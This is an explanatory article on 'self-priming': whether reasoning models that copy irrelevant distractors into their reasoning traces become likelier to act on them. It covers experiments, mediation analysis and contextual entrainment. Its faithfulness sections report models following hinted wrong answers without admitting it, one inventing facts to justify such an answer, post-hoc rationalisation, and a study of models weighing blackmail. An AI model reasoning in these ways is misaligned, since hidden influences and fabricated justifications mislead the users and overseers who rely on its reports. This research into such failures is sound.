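# Self-priming in reasoning traces and how restated distractors affect the final answer

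## Reasoning traces, distractors and the question at issue

Self-priming is a proposed source of error in reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. Prompts often contain irrelevant material, and models often copy some of it into their working. The proposal is that copying this material makes a model more likely to act on it, beyond the effect of having it in the prompt. The rival view is that the copying only accompanies errors that have another cause. The effect has no settled name in the research literature, and "self-priming" is a working label based on the psychologists' term for exposure to one thing making a related response more likely.

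A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes between reading the prompt and giving its answer. A distractor is material in the input that could seem relevant to the correct answer but is not.

### How a trace becomes input

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, attaches it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure in two lines:

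S₀ = the user's input

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

M is the model, Sₖ is the sequence after k steps, and ⊕ means appending. Only the sequence passes from one step to the next. The software also stores intermediate results to save work, but Levy and colleagues point out that the network could recompute all of them from the tokens. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word in each interval. After each reset, the person has only the whiteboard to work from, including anything they wrote earlier, whether sound or unsound.

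The prompt and the trace therefore form one sequence. Markers usually separate the user's part from the model's, and a model can learn to treat the two differently, but at every later step it has access to each token of the trace just as it has access to the prompt. If the trace repeats a fact from the prompt, the model computes the rest of the trace, and then the answer, from a sequence that contains the fact twice. The effect of the second copy, if any, depends on how M uses it, which the formula does not specify.

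### Reasoning models

Well before reasoning models existed, people could get language models to write out intermediate steps by showing them a worked example or adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models learn to do this in training. The first widely known one was o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 papers of the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more training and with more test-time compute, the computation spent while answering, which in a reasoning model depends mostly on how many reasoning tokens it writes. But Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy falls as the trace gets longer.

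OpenAI published little about the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a good deal more. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, which was instructed to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each training question, the system sampled 16 responses and scored them by rule, with one reward for a correct final answer and one for keeping to the format. It then adjusted the model towards the responses that scored above the group's average. During training, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer. The reward placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning, so a response that copied out an irrelevant fact and still reached the right answer scored as well as one that left the fact out.

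Some repetition is a normal part of how these systems work. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, a Claude model that thinks before answering "restates what is being asked", tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. The same documentation says that developers receive at most a summary of the trace and cannot turn thinking off in several current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Outside researchers therefore cannot count what such a model repeats or compare its answers with and without a trace. Studies that need the full text have to use models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's, or be done by people with access inside a company.

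Even the full text would not settle the matter by itself. Levy and colleagues argue that a trace can drive a computation without describing it faithfully. They give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on) but adds ten to every number it writes down and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back. The program depends on the written sequence, but a reader who takes the numbers at face value will misunderstand them. Similarly, the wording of a sentence in a trace is a poor guide to whether, or how much, the sentence affects the answer.

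### A running example

A small problem makes the question concrete.

> A shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens. The owner is 57. How many pens are there?

The answer is 12, and the owner's age is a distractor. Consider three traces a model might write, all invented for the purpose.

- **The age goes unmentioned.** "There are 3 boxes with 4 pens in each. 3 × 4 = 12." Answer: 12.
- **The age comes up and the model dismisses it.** "There are 3 boxes of 4 pens. The owner is 57, but that has nothing to do with the pens. 3 × 4 = 12." Answer: 12.
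- **The age comes up and the model uses it.** "There are 3 boxes of 4 pens, and the owner is 57. 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 57 = 69." Answer: 69.

In the last trace, writing "the owner is 57" may have caused the model to add the age. Equally, the model may have been going to add the age from the moment it processed the prompt, in which case the restatement was an early sign of the mistake and deleting it would have changed nothing. The trace would look the same either way, so telling the two apart requires knowing what the model would have answered without the restatement.

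The trace that dismisses the age also puts a second "57" into the sequence, yet its answer is right. The dismissal may even have helped by labelling the number as irrelevant for every later step. Counting mentions therefore mixes repetition that might do harm with repetition that might do good. A count also can't show whether restating a distractor had any influence, because a trace that openly uses the distractor, as in "12 + 57", will contain it either way.

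### Kinds of distractor

The owner's age is only one sort of irrelevant material, and results for one sort need not carry over to the next.

Off-topic text is the simplest kind of distractor. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) attach to each question either a random document or a random earlier conversation between another user and a chatbot. For the pens problem, this might be a page about the history of a football club. Nothing in it resembles an answer, but it takes up room and may contain numbers.

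On-topic facts are part of the problem's scene and seem relevant to the answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM-NoOp, a set of school arithmetic problems with added statements that seem relevant but play no part in the solution. "Last year the shop sold its pens in boxes of 6" would be such a statement, because it mentions boxes and pens and includes the right kind of number to multiply by 3. The owner's age is a milder case, since it is part of the scene but has little to do with the counting.

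A misleading hint goes further and proposes an answer. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) uses several forms. One attributes a wrong option to an authority ("Wikipedia claims the answer is"), another suggests the wrong option in a question, and a third places the misleading cue inside the material the model has to judge. A hint doesn't have to disrupt a calculation, since the model can go wrong simply by repeating it. Hints also fit the definition of a distractor less well than the other types do. A report of what an encyclopaedia contains is ordinarily some evidence, so a model that gives it weight is not plainly unreasonable.

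Hard negatives are distractors that resemble the question or the evidence for its answer. The term comes from document retrieval, where it means a passage that is close to a query's topic but does not answer the query, so a search system is likely to return it by mistake. In the pens example, a hard negative might be "The shop across the road has 5 boxes of 4 pens", which could lead a model to answer 20.

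Researchers make hard negatives in different ways, so the label covers rather different objects. Lee and colleagues have a language model write one for each question and then filter out any that would help with the solution. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, look for real documents on the same subject as the one that holds the answer. They discard near-duplicates and anything that gives the answer away, then check the rest by hand. Their random distractors are the hard negatives of other questions, which keeps the two groups similar in length and origin, so a difference in their effects can mostly be attributed to topic.

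In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) vary the number of distractors and their similarity to the problem independently, while keeping the underlying problem fixed. In their arithmetic tasks, a highly similar distractor shares the target problem's topic but calls for a different operation. Keeping the problem fixed matters because a model can also fail when a question is hard, and comparing two different questions would not show whether the distractors or the difficulty caused the failure.

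### The GSM-IC study

Systematic work on distractors in arithmetic goes back to 2023, before reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) started with 100 school problems, each of which at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They built the dataset GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context) by making variants of these problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. Their templates varied whether the added sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it named someone connected with a character in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the numbers already there. The researchers checked by hand that no addition changed the right answer. The full set has 58,052 problems, and they tested 4,000 of them on two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5.

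With a worked example in the prompt to elicit step-by-step reasoning, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version of only 6% of the problems. That figure makes the model look worse than it is, because the sample held about forty versions of each problem and one error on any of them counted as a failure. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on-topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic. Overall accuracy on the altered problems rose from 72.4% to 77.8% when the prompt told the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, and to 88.1% when the majority answer from 20 attempts was used.

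One of the errors in the paper is directly relevant to self-priming. Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is how much she spends in a year. The correct answer is $48. The irrelevant sentence added to the problem is about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. When the prompt led the model to split the problem into sub-questions, it used the 10 and answered $960. When the prompt asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model copied out the whole problem, including the irrelevant sentence, then multiplied 8 by 12 to get $96 without using the 10. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of the irrelevant sentence in the reasoning steps can cause a wrong answer.

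This is an early statement of something close to self-priming. The support for it is thin because it rests on examples, with no rerun that left out the copied sentence. The model's correct solution to the original problem included the step that Maria buys a bar every two months, but its failed solution copied the problem text and never wrote that step. The missing step could explain the $96 just as well as the shampoo does.

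Later models handle these sentences far better. Gema and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini GSM-IC problems with the most troublesome kind of added sentence, which is on topic and has overlapping characters and numbers of similar size. Accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned, and the researchers describe the distractors as "easy". A current model would almost certainly answer 12 to the pens problem too. The problem illustrates the question, but evidence about current models has to come from harder material.

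### Three premises

The claim that models prime themselves breaks down into three premises, each of which could fail while the others hold.

**Models restate distractors.** People who build models know that models restate the question, but models may not restate the irrelevant parts as readily as the relevant ones. A model that had learned to pick out the relevant details, here the boxes and the pens, would not repeat the owner's age in its reasoning trace, so the trace would contain no distractor to prime the answer.

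**Restated text is more likely to be reused.** This claim compares text the model has restated with the same text appearing only in the prompt. In the pens problem, it means that 57 is more likely to enter the arithmetic after the model writes "the owner is 57" than after an otherwise identical trace without those words. The second copy might raise the chance, make no difference because the model already had access to the first, or lower the chance if the model also dismisses the detail.

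**The reuse changes answers.** This premise holds only if some wrong answers would have been right without the restatement. Reuse may make no difference to whether the answer is right. A model can add 57 to 12, then correct itself because pens and years cannot be added, and return to 12. It can also be heading for a wrong answer before it restates anything, and reuse the distractor only as part of that mistake.

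## What self-priming means and how it could be measured

Comparing a model's answers with and without a restatement gives a way to measure self-priming. Suppose a model answers the same prompt many times, and the prompt contains a distractor. Some of the answers will be distractor-driven, meaning that they use the distractor in the way it invites, as 69 does in the pens problem. A researcher then goes back to each trace, removes the restatement, and has the model write everything after that point again without it. Self-priming is the difference between the two rates:

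self-priming = P(distractor-driven answer | distractor in prompt, trace as written) − P(distractor-driven answer | distractor in prompt, restatement removed, rest regenerated)

Both terms use the same prompt, so the distractor's presence in it cannot explain the difference. The result is an average over all traces, including those with no restatement to remove. If a model restates the owner's age in half its traces, an average effect of 11 percentage points means an effect of 22 points in those traces.

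### An example with numbers

In an illustrative example, a model gives the distractor-driven answer on 2% of clean prompts, where only some other mistake can lead to it. The rate is 20% when the distractor is in the prompt, and 9% when the distractor is there but the model is blocked from restating it.

- Total effect of the distractor: 20 − 2 = 18 points.
- Direct effect, which does not pass through the restatement: 9 − 2 = 7 points.
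- Self-priming: 20 − 9 = 11 points.

The 7 points of "direct" influence include any influence that passes through the trace without the model repeating the distractor. For example, a distractor might lead the model to skip a check.

The split comes from mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. To isolate the drug's direct effect, Pearl imagines giving patients the drug while holding their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. Here the distractor corresponds to the drug and the restatement to the aspirin. A clean prompt contains no distractor to restate, so holding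 the aspirin at its no-drug level corresponds to blocking restatement altogether, which is the 9% condition.

For the indirect effect, Pearl withholds the drug and gives patients the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, apply this idea to hints in prompts. Let x be the question, c the trace a model writes for it, c_h the trace it writes when the question comes with a hint, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Their indirect effect is the average of

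p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Both terms use the clean question, whereas in self-priming the distractor stays in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava also swap the whole trace, so their figure includes every way the hint changed the reasoning, not only repetition.

### When the two routes interact

The 7 and the 11 always add up to 18 because the 9% cancels out. But calling them the prompt's share and the restatement's share assumes that the two routes do not interact, so that the restatement would add the same 11 points even if the distractor were missing from the prompt. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model restates the distractor in every trace unless blocked. A researcher writes "the owner is 57" into traces on clean prompts, and 5% of the answers are distractor-driven.

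| | No restatement | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 2% | 5% |
| Distractor in prompt | 9% | 20% |

The restatement adds 3 points on a clean prompt and 11 when the distractor is also in the prompt. The total of 18 is therefore 7 points from the prompt alone, 3 from the restatement alone, and 8 that arise only when both are present. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives VanderWeele's general form of this split, which has a fourth part that is zero here because a clean prompt leads to no restatement. Interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a textbook example in which a drug activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the protein does anything alone, so the separate direct and indirect effects are both zero while the total effect is not.

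If self-priming is defined by subtraction, the 11 points include all 8 shared points. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, warn that when the two routes interact, subtracting a direct effect from the total no longer gives a meaningful indirect effect. The 11 points still have a narrower meaning here. Because clean prompts produce no restatements, 11 points is how far the error rate would fall if this model stopped restating this distractor. Someone deciding whether to prune traces needs that figure, but it doesn't measure the effect of a copied sentence on its own.

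Whether two routes interact also depends on the scale. The 8-point interaction in the table almost disappears when measured in odds, where the odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The distractor in the prompt multiplies the odds of a distractor-driven answer by about 4.8, and the restatement multiplies them by about 2.6. Together they multiply the odds by about 12, which is close to the 4.8 × 2.6 expected if the two did not interact.

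Some evidence suggests that models respond to hints in this multiplicative way. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer attached. On average, the suggestion raised that answer's log odds by roughly the same amount whether the model had been 10% or 90% likely to choose it without the suggestion. A one-unit increase in log odds raises a 10% probability to 23% and a 50% probability to 73%. If restatements work similarly, a study that reports only percentage-point changes will find larger effects on questions where the model was already uncertain.

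### What a test has to control for

Removing a passage also shortens the trace, may break its flow, and gives the model another try at the problem. As a control, the researcher should therefore delete a neutral passage, such as "Let me read the question again", of equal length and from a similar place, and have the model regenerate the rest in the same way. If that alone took distractor-driven answers from 20% to 17%, then 3 of the 11 points would come from the editing and only 8 from the restatement. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly proposes that any claim that the written trace drives the answer should show that the same amount of extra computation without the relevant content does not produce the same effect. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) uses a matched control inside the network, comparing the damage from overwriting the model's internal states at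 the trace's tokens with the damage from control replacements.

If a researcher edits only traces that ended in 69, some of the reruns will end in 12 by chance. The researcher can avoid mistaking these for an effect of the edit by choosing traces before looking at their answers, or by comparing the results with reruns of the same traces with the restatement left in.

The edited trace also has to be something the model might have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into traces in which models were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had effects close to zero on the decision. Sentences that the model had generated at that point, and that the researchers had selected for their meaning, had much larger effects. A clumsy edit can therefore hide a real influence. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning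 Traces* (2026) describes how this happens. After an insertion, a model would often stop reasoning at once, or start the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and drop the inserted text. The researchers rewrote their insertions in the model's style and, for the next 200 tokens, prevented it from ending its reasoning or using any of a list of such words. Blocking these responses makes sense when the goal is to get a model to follow a hint, but in a measurement of self-priming it would suppress corrections that might cancel the effect.

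The model has to regenerate everything after the edit, because a trace that still contains "12 + 57 = 69" nearly determines the answer. Asking for the answer in a new turn is also a problem, because the model can then solve the question from scratch, as Jia and Mu (2026) point out in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They cut the trace just after the altered step and make the model continue from there.

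However, regeneration can bring the deleted content back. Bogdan and colleagues note in *Thought Anchors* (2025) that a regenerated sentence often means much the same as the one it replaces. Macar and colleagues therefore check the whole new trace and keep regenerating until the deleted content no longer appears.

The block must also leave the model able to make the mistake, so it should cover sentences that report the owner's age but not the arithmetic. If software forbade the token "57" everywhere, the model could not write the mistaken sum "12 + 57", and errors would fall even if restating the age had never primed them.

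### Influence without mention

A distractor can change an answer without appearing in the trace. Much of the evidence concerns hints. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, with and without a hint such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and a second model judged whether the reasoning described the hint's influence. DeepSeek-R1 described it in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base.

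For the other six cues, DeepSeek-R1's rate was between 0% and 34%. One of these cues was a black square beside an answer, shown after examples in which a square had marked the correct answer. Some of the switches were due to chance, since 1–5% of answers changed without any cue, but the cues typically changed 10–30%.

The remaining 41% of professor cases include traces that mention the cue, because Chua and Evans told the judge that merely repeating it did not count. A trace that quoted the professor and then argued for D on other grounds would fall into this group, even though it contains a restatement and could involve self-priming. Other traces leave the cue out. In one of these, a model that normally answers correctly switches to the professor's wrong answer and supports it with invented facts about the culture in question.

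Later studies have found a wide range of acknowledgement rates. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The overall rate varied by up to 12.9 percentage points across three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a study of the answers alone will find far fewer.

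A hint can affect the answer through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention it. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a professor's hint toward a wrong answer made the model give that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". They also found that "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint, which suggests that it was reconsidering less.

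Zaman and Srivastava also found that traces classed as silent pushed small models towards the professor's answer. Their evidence is weaker because the model they used to detect mentions caught only 31% of human-labelled mentions, so some "silent" traces may have contained the hint. In both studies the trace as a whole affected the answer. Any influence that did not pass through a restatement is direct under the definition used here, so neither result shows self-priming.

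### Other effects that resemble self-priming

Anchoring on the prompt happens when a number or suggestion shifts the answer simply because it is there. Guo and colleagues found that "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" shifted answers about as much as the same hint from a friend. Two of the models still moved towards the suggested answer when the prompt described its source as never right. These experiments measure the total effect of the hint, and part of that effect might come from the model repeating it in the trace. If blocking the restatement left the shift unchanged, the anchoring would be direct. A second copy in the trace could matter more than the first, since Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that models treated an instruction in the prompt as the user's wish, but the same instruction in the trace as their own decision.

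An early error in a trace can also cause later ones. Jia and Mu changed one step in correct traces from Gemma-2-9B, a small non-reasoning model, and had the model continue from there. The mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and in 40.9% on the harder BIG-Bench Hard. The inserted steps were false or misleading, whereas "the owner is 57" is true but irrelevant. Self-priming could start a similar chain of errors if restating the age led the model to compute "12 + 57" and use the 69 in later steps. Removing the restatement would then prevent the later errors too. If the first mistake was a misreading of the number of boxes, removing the owner's age would not correct it.

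A model may also settle on an answer early and write its justification afterwards. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tests for it by cutting traces short after each sentence and asking for the answer. If the model answers 69 before it mentions the owner's age, the later mention cannot have caused that answer.

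Post-hoc reasoning also seems to occur without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether A is south of B and whether B is south of A. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both, changing their facts or arguments to fit. This happened on 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers accept that the wording may instead have changed which facts the models recalled, though they also found signs of the bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began.

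Overthinking depends on the length of the reasoning, and extra text of any kind can contribute to it. Arcuschin and colleagues found slightly more inconsistent answers when they raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. On some questions, the model declined to answer with the small budget but made up reasons for a yes or a no with the large one. The neutral-text control distinguishes overthinking from self-priming, which depends on the distractor's content.

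### Hard cases

A trace that dismisses a distractor also restates it, so helpful and harmful restatements can cancel out. Suppose half of a model's traces repeat the owner's age without comment, which raises distractor-driven answers by 20 points in that half, while the other half dismiss it, which lowers them by 20. The average effect is zero, so a study should report the two kinds separately. It can remove the whole sentence "The owner is 57, but that has nothing to do with the pens" to measure the combined effect of the copy and the dismissal, or remove only the second clause to measure what the dismissal adds.

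A model may also bring up a detail to check whether it is relevant, as in "Does the owner's age matter here?" Models may do this more often when they are unsure, which is probably also when they make more mistakes. If so, the number of such checks would correlate with errors even if every check helped. Comparing the same trace with and without the check avoids this problem, provided the version without it can still include a general question such as "Do I need every detail?" Otherwise the test removes relevance checking as well as the mention of the owner's age.

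Paraphrases make restatements hard to find. "The shopkeeper is in his late fifties" restates the age but doesn't contain "57", so a search for the number would miss it. Macar and colleagues compare sentences by numerical representations of their meaning and treat a pair as different if its similarity is below the median. This cut-off depends on the other sentences in the sample, and some loose paraphrases could be counted as different. Results that hold under both a strict and a loose criterion would be more convincing.

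The last difficulty arises when a distractor happens to point to the right answer. If the owner of the shop is 12 years old, a model that copies the age and a model that counts the pens will both answer 12. The definition covers distractor-driven answers whether they are right or wrong, so self-priming could in principle raise accuracy. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collects cases in which a hint turns a wrong answer into a right one and the trace never refers to the hint. *CRoS* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by giving wrong hints on questions that the model otherwise gets right, and uses open-ended questions so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer by chance. In the pens problem, a researcher could vary only the owner's age. A model whose answer changes from 12 to 57 when the age does is using the age, while one that answers 12 both times is probably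 counting the pens.

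## Why text already in context tends to be reused

A language model tends to give a token more probability once it is in the context, whether or not it is relevant. Researchers call this contextual entrainment. It is a plausible mechanism for self-priming, because copying a distractor such as "the owner is 57" from the prompt into a trace puts a second 57 in the context. But self-priming depends on the effect of that second copy, and studies of entrainment mostly measure the effect of the first.

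### The effect of one irrelevant word

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models to complete simple statements of fact, such as the colour of a mango's flesh. They put a short text before each question and measured how this changed the probability of a word from that text. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities with and without the added text, across all the kinds of fact tested. The mango question illustrates each kind of context.

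| Text before the mango question | Repeated word | Probability of repeated word | Probability of correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related: "On the inside, bananas are white." | white | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random: "Promotion" | Promotion | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

Random words like "promotion" became about ten times as likely even though they have no connection with fruit, so the effect doesn't require the model to mistake the text for evidence.

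Related text also raised the probability of the correct word, partly by making clear what kind of answer was needed. Without context, Llama's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russia and Russian, they shifted to "Spanish".

Meaning still affects the size of the effect. A false context sentence ("On the inside, bananas are green") boosted the false word more than a true sentence boosted the true word. The false sentence was about a different fruit from the one in the question, so it didn't contradict the correct answer.

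These gains are proportionally large, but they raised the random word's probability to only 0.35%, about a hundredth of the correct word's. Entrainment on this scale would rarely change a one-word answer. In a reasoning trace, the model has many more chances to use an irrelevant number, but it also has chances to correct the mistake.

### Measuring the change

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, express entrainment as a change in log-probability:

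Δ log π(w | c, q) = log π(w | c, q) − log π(w | q)

Here w is a token, q is the question, c is the added context, and π is the probability the model gives to w as the next token. Suppose the context raises a token from 2% to 6%. With natural logarithms, the change is −2.81 − (−3.91) = 1.1, so the token is about three times as likely. The same increase would take a token from 0.02% to 0.06%, which would hardly ever affect an answer, so the starting probability matters as much as the change.

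Niu and colleagues instead report many of their results in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A token's logit and its log-probability can change by different amounts, because its probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens.

### Whole sentences and larger models

Liu and Chu extended the measure to sentences by averaging the change over a sentence's tokens. In one example, the context is "Paris is part of France" and the question is which country Tokyo is in. They measured how much the context raised the probability that the model would answer with that same sentence. On factual questions, the average increase across six models was 2.02 per token, making each token about 7.5 times as likely. Twenty-six models from seven families showed the effect.

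The context also changed the six models' free-form answers. Average accuracy was 74.1% with no context, 55.9% after a true sentence about a different subject, and 46.5% after a false sentence about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France". The false sentence is misinformation, so its effect comes partly from the models treating the prompt as a source of facts, as well as from entrainment. The true sentence is closer to a distractor, and it lowered accuracy much less in instruction-tuned models than in base models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was 6.2 points in the instruction-tuned version and 34.7 points in the base version.

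Studies disagree about whether larger models are less prone to reusing text from their context. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested an older family, Cerebras-GPT, at sizes from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement about the subject of the question raised the false word's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. For a random word, the increase grew with model size, from 0.82 to 1.97. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have learned, but also copy arbitrary tokens more readily. Liu and Chu found that sentence-level entrainment fell with size for true statements but rose slightly for false ones. The two studies used different models and measures, and neither tested models while they were reasoning, so they don't show whether a current reasoning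 model is more or less likely than a small model to reuse the owner's age.

### Entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network responsible. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier positions in the sequence to the current one, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. They attached an on-off switch to each head and trained the switches to increase the correct answer's lead over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, the trained switches turned off 36 heads.

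With all heads active, adding a distracting sentence moved the distracting word from an average rank of about 1,757 among possible next tokens to about 38. With the 36 heads turned off, its average rank after such a sentence was about 1,290. The correct answer's lead was 10.76 logits without the distracting sentence, 7.69 with it, and 13.20 with the sentence present and the heads turned off. Performance on other tasks fell only slightly, so the intervention didn't work simply by damaging the model.

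The search found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each relation (a kind of fact, such as capitals, currencies or the colours of fruit). Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a task. But when they repeated the search five times for capital cities, any two runs shared only 32–55% of their combined heads. Some of the difference between relations may therefore come from randomness in the search.

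Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this with 19 relations in the same Llama model. They searched for a set of 80 heads on each relation separately and for one more set of 80 on a mixture of relations. Of the 80 heads in the mixed set, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. On average, the mixed set shared about 33 heads with a single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Turning off the mixed set restored the correct answer's lead slightly better than turning off the set found for the relation being tested.

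Heads found on one relation still worked best on that relation, less well on similar ones, and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that relations share a core of heads, while the effects of other heads depend on the relation. Liu and Chu's results are consistent with this. Turning off 2–4% of heads, chosen because they recurred across relations, cut the average sentence-level increase from 2.02 to 1.11, while turning off sets chosen for each relation cut it to almost zero.

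A shared core makes it more plausible that entrainment also affects numbers and names in reasoning traces. But all three studies used short factual questions, and Zheng and Shi measured recovery only in cases where the distractor had already reduced the correct answer's lead.

### Naming a word in order to avoid it

A model has to mention the owner's age in its trace to dismiss it. If mentioning a word makes it more likely to appear again, the dismissal might partly defeat its purpose. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar possibility with instructions of the form "do not mention X". The title refers to experiments in which people told not to think of a white bear thought of one anyway. The researchers built ReboundBench, a dataset of 5,000 prompts, and measured the probability of the forbidden word in nine models after up to 1,024 tokens of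 further text.

They report that the forbidden word became more likely right after the instruction, an effect they call ironic rebound. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or none. However, the baseline was the same kind of prompt followed by the longest stretches of further text, not a prompt that never named the word. In every case with a clear rebound, the effect had halved within the first quarter of the range of text lengths. Recency alone could produce this pattern if models are more likely to produce a word named a moment ago than one named a thousand tokens earlier. The results therefore don't establish that the words "do not" made the forbidden word more likely.

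The rebound also depended on the type of text after the instruction. It was generally strongest after on-topic text and weakest after repetition, which restated the surrounding content without naming the forbidden word. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the total rebound across text lengths was 2.83 after on-topic text and 0.31 after repetition, though Qwen3-14B showed almost no difference between the two. In the pens problem, such repetition would mean restating "3 boxes of 4 pens" after dismissing the age, not restating the age. The finding suggests that restating relevant material might help to suppress a distractor, but it does not support restating the distractor itself.

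*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 questions, with and without an instruction that named the expected answer and forbade it. The model used the forbidden word anyway on 624 questions. The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27% of these failures, but also in 13% of the successes. Overall, naming the word made it more likely in about one prompt in six. Most failures happened because the instruction lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it.

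The most relevant cases for a distractor are those where the model was already unlikely to use the word, just as a model is unlikely to answer 69 to the pens problem. In 1,004 of Rana's prompts, the word's initial probability was below 20%. The model avoided the word in 942 of these. In the other 62, the instruction raised its probability by an average of 41 percentage points, though this figure is high partly because looking only at failures favors cases with a high final probability. So naming something to exclude it usually works, but it can occasionally introduce an error that the model was otherwise unlikely to make.

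A dismissal in a trace also differs from these instructions, because it is a judgment that 57 is irrelevant and doesn't forbid the model from writing it. Rana's rates may therefore not apply to dismissals.

### What a second copy adds

The log-probability measure can also express the effect of a second copy. Let t₁ be a trace that restates the distractor c and t₀ a matched trace that doesn't. With c in the prompt both times, the effect on a token is

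log π(w | c, q, t₁) − log π(w | c, q, t₀)

The second copy might matter because it increases the count, because it is nearer the answer, or because the model wrote it.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the context of a small Llama model. As they added copies, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They trace this to the training text. In Wikipedia, a word is more likely to appear again the more often it has already appeared in a passage, and a model trained to predict such text learns the same pattern.

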